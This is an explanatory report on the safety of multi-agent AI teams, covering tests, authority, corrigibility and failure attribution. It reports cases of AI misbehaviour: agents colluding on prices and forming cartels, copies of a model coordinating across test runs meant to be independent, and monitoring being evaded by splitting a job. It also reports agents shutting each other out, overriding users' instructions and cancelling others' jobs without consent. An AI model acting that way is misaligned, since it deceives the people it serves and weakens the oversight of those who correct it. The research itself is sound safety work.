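On the sepsis task, the combination brought teams close to the single agent's score or above it with every model, and it also helped in the worst tenth of runs. On the news task, it brought teams within a few points of the single agent, except with Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points behind. The specification did not lead to more testing, so it probably helped by making the coders more cautious. On the consulting tasks, teams running Opus 4.1 beat the single agent when they had an ethics lead with authority over the other agents, and they did even better when they also had a specification.

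A group chat for all nine agents gave very uneven results. On sepsis it added 54 points with Mythos Preview and 16 with Opus 4.7, but nothing with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Review was unreliable too, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. This was true whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders checked each other or the manager checked everyone.

The researchers told each of the eight coders that it was personally responsible for the safety of the complete program and should fix any problem it saw, in any module. On sepsis this did not close the gap, although giving much the same job to only one coder closed it with most models. The eight coders had the information and permission they needed, so ignorance of the safety goal cannot fully explain the failure. This result is better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the 84 percent figure,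 because the researchers controlled which teams received which instruction.

In design B, a similar remedy would be to make one agent responsible for getting the part delivered by Friday. That agent would need to see every supplier's offer and be able to reopen the shortlist. Telling the Scout, the Analyst and the Buyer that delivery is everyone's concern would probably be less effective.

### Was the team wrong?

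Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, because their software worked most easily with Anthropic's tools for building agents. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tried, which is a reason not to assume that every developer's models behave this way. Those models were weaker, though, and one could barely operate as a team, so the finding does not show that other developers have solved the problem.

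Both studies also treat the single agent as the standard. Srinivasan and colleagues justify this by saying that the single agent shows how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the conflict between the goals. On sepsis, however, single agents running Mythos Preview fell well short of the 95 percent goal. Teams with a safety lead and a specification scored 84 points above the ordinary team. No score can exceed 100, so the ordinary team caught at most 16 percent of cases on average. The single agent scored about 59 points higher than the ordinary team, so it caught at most about 75 percent.

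The single agent is therefore a poor model of ideal behaviour, but still a useful comparison. Developers mostly test single agents, so a firm that relies on those tests needs to know whether its team of agents will behave the same way.

A more serious objection is that the team may have struck a different balance between safety and staying within budget, both of which are legitimate goals. A hospital with a fixed budget cannot treat everyone, and a program that did so would earn a perfect safety score at four times the permitted cost. A higher safety score therefore doesn't make a program better overall. Some of the remedies may have worked by making the agents treat more patients rather than by helping them identify which patients to treat.

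But a different balance between lives and money is easier to defend if somebody chose it. Discharging a patient with sepsis saves $3,500 in this task, and a team could in principle have discussed whether that was worth a death. Yet on average an agent saw patients come to harm in only about a quarter of the ordinary teams' runs. Some of the other runs may have had little harm to see. In the rest, the balance resulted from eight separately written modules, and no agent had looked at the result.

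### What a firm should test

A firm can test the model, an agent in its role, the handoff between two agents or the whole system. Each test can find faults that the others miss.

Testing the model takes the least work, and it is worth doing because any fault in the model will be in every copy. But the model in design B would probably pass a test that asked whether to buy a part that arrives too late. Testing the Scout in its role, by checking its shortlist against the offers, would show that it drops expensive suppliers even when only they can deliver on time.

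In a handoff test, testers change what one agent receives and observe what it does next. For example, the firm could give the Analyst a shortlist without delivery dates and see whether it asks for them. Anthropic tested something similar with an agent that had to make decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four informants. One informant sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still got about 85 percent of its decisions right, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

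Even the wording of an honest message can change another agent's decision. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, studied agents that assessed loan applications one after another. When an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", the agent acting as risk manager rejected 23 percent more applications than when it received the same data in neutral words.

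The order of the agents also affected the decision. Bajaj and colleagues gave four agents fixed roles, such as regulator and consumer advocate, and tried all 24 possible orders. With a small Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67 percent to more than 95 percent depending on the order alone. With a larger model, the rate varied less, but still by at least 14 points. This may be partly because the last agent made the final decision, and changing the order could change which role went last.

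Their paper goes too far in arguing that safety depends on this arrangement and not on the model. When the four agents assessed each application separately and a fifth combined their votes, the small model approved about 98 percent of applicants, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters still approved good risks more often than bad ones. The models were also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test a team in the order in which it will work. A team of eight can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so a firm cannot test them all and would have to test again after a change.

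Only a test of the whole system can show whether the pieces work together. To test design B, the firm would supply offers in which one expensive supplier can deliver by Friday, and see which supplier the Buyer pays. It would have to repeat the test many times, because a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs one time in ten, while 30 runs have a 4 percent chance. If the system fails, tests of the roles and handoffs can help locate the fault.

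Some harms arise only when several agents interact. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Testing a single seller could not have revealed this, because it would have had no one to collude with.

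In another experiment, agents shared a computer system that could run a limited number of jobs. They set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this might only have wasted some capacity, but together they made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### How far system cards test teams

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) found very little about teams in these cards. The card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what several agents could do together. The only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

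According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic began training it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. But the Arena tests competitors, so its results are little evidence of how a cooperative team, such as the manager and eight coders, would behave.

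Two system cards appeared in September, after Anderson's article. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes safety tests of the model "as an agent in Claude Code and computer use settings". An agent in Claude Code can start subagents, so such a test may involve more than one agent, but it does not compare a team with a single agent on the same task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

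Tests of single agents can also become tests of groups by accident. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs that were meant to be independent. Anyone who tests one agent at a time therefore has to check that it isn't interacting with other agents.

Monitoring agents one at a time has a similar weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring in 2025 by dividing a harmful job into parts that each looked harmless. For the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Zhang and colleagues kept the agents off the internet, had one program check every command and file edit before it ran, and had another review the team's actions separately.

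A developer cannot test every team its customers might build, but it could give the same tasks to a single agent and to a few standard teams, and publish the difference in the system card. Srinivasan and colleagues have released the software they used to make this kind of comparison.

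## Who gives the orders and who can stop an action

When a test reveals a fault in a team, somebody needs the power to correct it. The manager who wanted the machine part by Friday could have used three powers: to instruct, to permit and to stop. Instructing an agent means telling it what to aim for. Permitting means setting what it can do, such as which tools it can call and how much it can spend. Stopping means ending a single action or a whole run.

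An instruction enters the agent's context and has an effect only if the model follows it. The harness or the program behind a tool enforces permissions, whatever the model writes. If the Buyer's instructions forbid payments above $5,000, the Buyer can still misread a price and send $50,000, but a limit at the bank would block the payment.

In design A, the single agent, all three powers are in one place. The manager's request and the standing instructions are in the same context, and one harness checks every tool call. Once someone halts the loop, the agent takes no further action, but halting it does not reverse a payment that has already gone through.

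Design B divides each power. The firm's staff wrote the three roles, but the Analyst also told the Buyer whom to pay through its ranking. Each agent has its own tools, so somebody has to decide what each agent may do. Stopping the Scout after it has handed over the shortlist does not stop the Buyer. With an orchestrator, a stop command has to reach every subagent and any agents they have started.

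### Whose instructions count

An agent reads text from many sources, and much of it looks like orders, so developers set rules about which text has authority. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) bases authority on a party's role in the conversation, whether that party is a person or an AI. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so a subagent should normally follow its assignment, within the same limits that apply to a human operator's instructions.

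A subagent has no authority over the orchestrator, so the orchestrator should treat what it returns as information, even if the text contains a command. The constitution applies similar reasoning to approvals. If an agent has no authority to approve a payment, its message that the payment is approved counts only as a report that somebody approved it, no matter how many agents pass it on.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's fixed rules above instructions from developers and users. In the 2025 versions, a tool's output has no authority by default, although a developer or user can give it some. Under the Model Spec too, then, an orchestrator that calls a subagent as a tool should treat the subagent's answer as information rather than an instruction.

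In design B, the Analyst's ranking had the firm's authority because the firm had told the Buyer to pay the top-ranked supplier. The Buyer therefore had good reason to follow the ranking, but if the Analyst had also said that the manager no longer needed the part by Friday, the Buyer should have checked with the manager.

These documents describe how developers want models to behave, but training can produce different behavior. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its models to work as subagents was an important reason agents deferred to one another during the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent that has learned to take assignments from other agents may also take them from an agent with no right to give them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction or shutdown from its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any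 instruction, even a malicious one. To be corrigible, a subagent has to know who its legitimate principals are, and a short assignment from an orchestrator may not include that information.

### Narrower permissions at each step

Permissions should get narrower each time an agent delegates, so that each agent has only the access its own job requires. This principle is usually called least privilege. The companion report on managing agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists it first among ten principles, which also include interruptibility and human oversight.

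Suppose an orchestrator that can spend the firm's money starts a Scout, an Analyst and a Buyer, and gives all three its permissions. Four agents can now pay suppliers. The Scout reads pages written by strangers, and if it mistakes a sales offer for an instruction, it can pay the seller immediately. If only the Buyer can pay, the same mistake produces a bad shortlist that someone can still correct. The Buyer's permission can also be narrower than the orchestrator's, allowing only one payment, up to a fixed amount, to a supplier the firm has approved.

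None of this would have prevented the late delivery, because narrow permissions limit the damage a bad decision can do but do little to improve the decision. The Buyer paid an acceptable price to an approved kind of supplier, but for delivery too late in the week. To prevent that, the permission would have to include a condition about the delivery date, and whoever sets the permission would have to know that the date matters.

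An agent can have permission to read information without having permission to act on it. The Buyer needed to see the delivery dates, and letting it read every offer would have risked little unless the offers were confidential. Some agents should also have broader permissions than others. The safety lead that helped the teams in the sepsis experiment needed permission to change any file because its job covered the whole program.

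### Who can reach the other agents

A firm can set permissions only for agents it controls. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three levels according to how much common governance the agents can be assumed to share:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent, as an insurer might with its own system for processing claims. It can change or stop any part of the system by itself.
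- **Federated governance.** Several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. No organisation can control the whole system alone, and their incentives may conflict.
- **Open environments.** Agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority. Some failures appear only across a whole population of agents.

Reid and colleagues advise a firm to identify the level first, choose controls that suit its risks and then decide whether to deploy the system at all. After that, the firm should keep governing the system and recognise the limits of its own control. Design B is at the first level. If the Scout begins to negotiate with suppliers' agents on a marketplace, the firm can still halt the Scout, but it needs the marketplace's rules or the supplier's cooperation to halt anything else. The levels are useful mainly because they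 show who can act. Reid and colleagues also point out to policymakers the risks that no existing body can control, but they do not recommend policies.

Conflicts can arise even within one system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user may all have a claim on the same agent. Better engineering alone can't settle whose interests should come first, because that is partly a question of values.

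### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of agents in which each agent served one of the people sharing a resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The agents in a team had no built-in common goal, but compromise was possible. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

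The table gives the results for Opus 5. The agents in the teams could send each other messages or leave each other comments. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | What helped the team |
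|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Firmer booking instructions |
| Group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | No ordering with messages unread |

In the fourth setting, the measure was whether the final order or booking met one user's particular request, such as having only a side dish. On average, teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, although some models' teams did almost as well in the clinic when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call.

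With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. Among agents running Sonnet 5, 66 percent acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. The tools let agents cancel or shrink other users' jobs. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did this without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Narrower permissions would have protected individual users but might have lowered the group's total.

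A lead helped at every team size. In some versions the lead held the only tools that could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one, so an agent that could not permit or stop anything could still improve the result by giving instructions. When leads of either kind were told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight also outperformed the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

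In the release queue, agents for four users each had a repair to merge before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Opus 5 agents that had the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. To do the same, Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last repair.

In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on facts that came from a relative, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent, but the comparison isn't fair because the coordinator didn't receive the new instructions.

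Letting only a lead agent place the group orders barely helped. When the researchers reran failed runs with this restriction, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47.4 percent of them, compared with 45.5 percent for a plain rerun. The problem was that the agent placing the order often did so before seeing the request. Across four models, somebody had sent that agent the request in at least 94 percent of runs, but it had entered the agent's context before the order in only 47 to 67 percent. A limit on permission worked better. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, the rate of honoured requests rose to 73.1 percent.

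Users may also want things that no compromise can satisfy. In another of its August experiments, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about one another at first, and they had four hours. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, in which one agent shut the others out;
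- withdrawal, in which all but one gave up;
- truce, in which all of them agreed to a resolution;
- no settlement.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, though in some an agent first used force and then reversed it. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never reached a settlement.

The agents had permission to change the same program, but they had no common superior to tell them which version the firm wanted. Even a truce between them can take a decision away from the people entitled to make it. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In many truces the agents asked a human to step in, which is a better outcome because the choice of language belonged to the users.

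### When each agent accepts correction and the group does not

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a firm can have such problems even if it uses only agents that accept correction. The paper starts from a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which one agent is considering one action. The agent is unsure of the action's value to a human, $u$, which may be positive or negative. The agent can act at once, wait for the human to decide, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

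The human knows $u$ but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(u)\,u] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0).$$

The agent has reason to wait because the human will probably block a harmful action and allow a good one. If the agent's belief about $u$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is corrigible exactly when $|\mu| \leq \sigma^2/2\beta$. The agent therefore has less reason to wait if it is confident (small $\sigma$) or thinks the human is erratic (large $\beta$). With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the limit on $|\mu|$ is 0.5.

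Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already modelled two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, including a defending agent that faces an adversary. Agrawal and colleagues ask more generally when corrigibility carries over from agents to a group. They call an agent individually corrigible if it is willing to wait when all the others are off. Their definition for a group uses Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own, and considers only those in which agents do not choose at random. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is such an equilibrium and if, in every such equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

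In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. For each combination, the table lists agent 1's expectation first and agent 2's second.

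| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to wait. If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expectation from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Once both have launched, neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is the only equilibrium, although both agents expected more when both were waiting. Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

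The problem disappears if the values of the two actions add up. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so the agent still prefers to wait. This holds for any number of agents. But even a small departure from additive values can change the agent's preference. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign alone is below the limit of 0.5, so it prefers to wait. If the other campaign is certain to run, however, the agent's own campaign adds 0.55, and it prefers to launch.

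The advertising agents are already close to the limit and gain only a few hundredths by launching, so the example shows that the failure is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would occur. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining the two values, and consider it the norm. Their agents calculate expected values exactly, choose at the same time without communicating, and know one another's beliefs, which do not change. The paper doesn't test language models, which may behave differently.

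Another assumption, that either agent can launch its campaign over the manager's objection, matters more for a firm. If the advertising platform accepted only campaigns that the manager had signed, the agents could not launch unsigned ones even if they preferred to. A firm that controls permissions does not have to rely entirely on its agents' willingness to wait.

Agents with different overseers may be harder to manage. An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. In Agrawal and colleagues' invented scores, each system gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither system can raise its score by changing its choice alone. The group counts as incorrigible because the systems could settle on acting, even though they might settle on waiting. The proofs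 cover only a single overseer.

### How much authority to centralise

The case for central authority is that someone can set priorities for the whole job. In the release queue, the coordinator put the more valuable of two repairs first at least 97 percent of the time, while the teams did so in 19 to 49 percent of cases. Central authority also makes it clear whom to instruct and lets a single stop command end the run.

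A coordinator that misunderstands the priorities gets them wrong for everyone. Somebody also has to appoint it, and it has to see every user's request, which competing firms may not allow. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no lead.

Dividing authority gives other agents a chance to catch a mistake. The agent doing the checking needs its own information and the power to stop the action. A Buyer that could see the original deadline and refuse to pay without a delivery date would have caught the problem.

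More checks also mean more mistaken refusals. If five agents must all approve a purchase, and each independently refuses 2 percent of good purchases by mistake, together they will block nearly 10 percent of them. If a part is needed by Friday, the delay may do as much harm as a bad purchase. Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can be worse. If someone stops a clinic's agent after it has cancelled a routine appointment but before it has rebooked the patient, that patient has no appointment.

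A firm can avoid some of this by assigning the three powers separately. Having one source of priorities helps prevent conflicting instructions. Most agents should have narrow permissions, because each extra agent that can pay adds a way to lose money. The power to stop an action can be shared more widely where a mistaken stop does little harm, provided that one named person can resolve disputes quickly. In design B, the manager would set the deadline and only the Buyer could pay. Either the Analyst or the Buyer could hold the payment, and the manager would decide whether to release it.

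## Finding the decision that caused an outcome

The part arrived too late, and the manager has a record of what three agents did. To prevent another late purchase, the manager needs to know which decision to change. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. They disagree about what counts as the cause, and using the two main definitions can lead them to attribute the same failure to different agents.

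### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most experiments follow Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs that appeared in May 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write its definition as a formula. Take a failed run, correct what one agent did at step $i$, and let the rest of the run unfold from there. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

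$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \tilde{\tau}_i \text{ succeeds} \,\},$$

where $\tilde{\tau}_i$ is the run with step $i$ corrected.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails:

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \text{every continuation of } \tau_{\le t} \text{ fails} \,\},$$

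where $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$.

The definitions can give different answers when a later agent could have caught an earlier mistake. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. The Who&When definition attributes the failure to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed the error.

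In the supplier example, both definitions identify the Buyer. The loss here is any payment for a part that arrives after Friday. The firm avoids it if the Buyer checks the delivery date, because the Buyer would then hold the payment. The firm also avoids it if the Scout keeps the punctual supplier on the list and the Analyst gives weight to delivery. Both of these changes are needed, because the Analyst would otherwise rank the punctual supplier, which is expensive, below the cheap ones, or would have only late suppliers on its list. Only the Buyer could have prevented the loss without help, and it could have done so any time before it paid.

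Now suppose the Buyer could not hold a payment and had to pay whichever supplier came first. No single correction would then save the purchase, so no step would be decisive under the Who&When definition. If the Analyst had to choose from the Scout's shortlist, the purchase could no longer be saved once the Scout had made that list. The agents' messages could be identical in both versions, so the manager has to know what each agent could do as well as what it wrote.

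### Sharing the loss among three agents

*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, reports that researchers have not agreed on what attribution should identify (2026), and that failures often result from several stages together. One way to deal with joint failures is to give each agent a share. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added. For attribution, "adding" an agent can mean correcting its mistake. If $v(C)$ is 1 when correcting the agents in group $C$ prevents the loss and 0 when it does not, agent $i$'s share is

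$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\,\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $P_i$ is the group corrected before $i$ in a given order. Three agents have six possible orders, and in each of them one correction prevents the loss.

| Order of correction | Correction that prevents the loss |
|---|---|
| Scout, Analyst, Buyer | Analyst |
| Analyst, Scout, Buyer | Scout |
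| Scout, Buyer, Analyst | Buyer |
| Analyst, Buyer, Scout | Buyer |
| Buyer, Scout, Analyst | Buyer |
| Buyer, Analyst, Scout | Buyer |

The Scout and the Analyst each prevent the loss in one order out of six, so each has a share of 1/6. The Buyer prevents it in four, so its share is 2/3. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the method to language-model agents, calls such an allocation fair because agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that makes no difference gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. The calculation takes much more work as teams grow. With ten agents, an investigator would have to know the outcome of correcting each of 1,024 possible groups.

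A share is less useful when several mistakes were each enough to cause the harm. Once the Buyer had failed to check, either the Scout's omission or the Analyst's ranking was enough to make the part late. Under the usual test, a mistake is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Neither of these two mistakes counts as a cause under that test, because the other would still have made the part late.

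Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation can identify such causes. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a version that Halpern revised in 2015. A set of actions $X$ is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while a set of other facts $W$ stays as it actually was. No smaller set of actions may pass the same test. Each action in the set then has a degree of responsibility of

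$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|},$$

where the bars count the members of each set. Changing the Buyer's action alone is enough, so its degree is 1. The Scout and the Analyst form a second cause together, and each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees are not shares of the loss, so they do not have to add up to 1.

| Method | Scout | Analyst | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one agent at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
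| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

None of these calculations takes into account whose job it was to check the date. The Buyer's share would be 2/3 whether the firm had told it to check every date or to pay the top-ranked supplier without question. Du and Chen call Shapley attribution "blind to duty" for this reason. Chen and colleagues consider duties when they label real failures, although their formula doesn't include them. They blame a later agent for missing an error only if its role explicitly included checking for that error. If the Buyer had no such duty, the decisive step under their rule would move back to the Scout, provided that the Analyst had to use the list.

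### Naming the step from a transcript

Research on multi-agent failures began by classifying them. In March 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, covering flaws in system design, coordination between agents and the checking of results. They derived it from 150 traces and later applied it to more than 1,600. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the taxonomy showed that poor coordination and design do as much harm as individual models' errors. It gave developers names for faults, and design changes improved results by 9.4 and 15.6 percent. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that failures to check results were also common in successful runs. Finding one in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

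Who&When asks for a particular agent and step. It contains 184 failed runs, 58 from a team that its developers designed by hand and 126 from a system that assembles a new team for each task. Experts read the traces and settled on a decisive step for each run after several rounds of discussion. The original study tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
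- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive error.
- **Binary search.** The model chooses the half of the trace that contains the error, then halves that part again until one step is left.

The best of these methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, and the highest accuracy for identifying the right step was 14.2 percent. Liao and colleagues compare the three methods with random guessing and their own method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two kinds of team.

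| Method | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

For the assembled teams, all three early methods were slightly worse than guessing at identifying the step that caused the outcome. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps, and a judge can pick the right agent even when it picks the wrong mistake.

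Liao and colleagues' method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, works backwards through the steps whose output that step used, and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an unsuccessful action. A model then estimates which repair, among up to four candidate steps, would have saved the run. Without the part that follows errors from step to step, accuracy on the hand-designed team's steps fell from 32.8 to 1.7 percent. The method used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so its gains did not depend on a newer one.

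*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea with newer models. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. The table contained the film missing from the count, so the error was in the comparison, not the search. Using the model GLM-5.2, the method named the right agent in 72.3 percent of the 184 cases and the right step in 52.7 percent. When the same model read each trace all at once, it named the right agent in 62.5 percent and the right step in 17.9 percent.

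Better models also help the older methods. In Deng and colleagues' tests, binary search with Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 37.5 percent of cases. Developers can also train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* describes making training data by replaying runs and inserting faults. On that dataset, a specialised model in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) named the right agent in 81.0 percent of cases and the right step in 63.3 percent, while prompted general models found the right step in at most 33 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with those on Who&When, because the failures are different.

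### How far to trust the labels

The scores also depend on whether the labels are right. When Chen and colleagues had experts independently label 220 failures, agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure, since a run may have more than one reasonable explanation.

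*Who&When Pro* avoids much of this problem by creating failures with a known cause. Its researchers replay the start of a successful run exactly and then insert an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they keep only the runs that the error caused to fail, leaving 12,326 cases. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3 percent of a sample of 300.

But the simple all-at-once method, using the same model, already reached 69.7 percent on that sample, compared with 17.9 percent on Who&When. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, or their labels may be less open to dispute. Either way, a firm should not expect 80 percent accuracy on its own failures.

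A judge can also score badly because it defines the decisive step differently from the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied runs in which agents left part of an airline or retail task undone. In the labels, the decisive step was where the agent gave up, usually at the end. Always naming the last step matched the labels in 67 to 96 percent of cases across three sets of runs, which was better than any method the study tested. One model identified the labeled step in 41 percent of cases on one set and 5 percent on another. After the researchers told it that the decisive step was where the agent gave up, its scores rose to 85 and 31 percent.

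### What a trace leaves out

A trace often records what each agent wrote but not what it read. In the supplier example, a ranking without the punctual supplier could mean that the Analyst rejected that supplier or never saw it. The shortlist the Analyst received would show which happened. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures are ones that developers could not reliably attribute from the agents' outputs alone.

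They tested fuller records on their own 220 failures. With only the agents' outputs, their best method for reading traces named the right agent in 54 percent of cases and the right step in 17 percent. Adding the system's design, the instructions and the exact text each agent received raised these figures to 66 and 30 percent. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In one team, accuracy was 8 percent for decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52 percent for those in the last third.

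A single agent's trace is all in one place, which should make attribution easier, but results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this is not enough to make the decisive step easy to find. One of the three systems they tested was a single coding agent, and they treated its planning, coordination and tool use as separate components that could be at fault. With full records, the method found the right component in 63.6 percent of cases and the right step in 29.6 percent. For the other two systems, which were teams of agents, it found the right agent in about 67 percent of cases and the right step in about 31 percent. These figures don't support a direct comparison between the designs, because the coding agent had different tasks and only 44 failures.

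A single agent's trace may also include its written reasoning, which appears to explain directly why it acted. The people running the agent often cannot read most of this reasoning. In tests reported in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced an average of 3,491 tokens per diagnosis, of which 3,385 were hidden reasoning.

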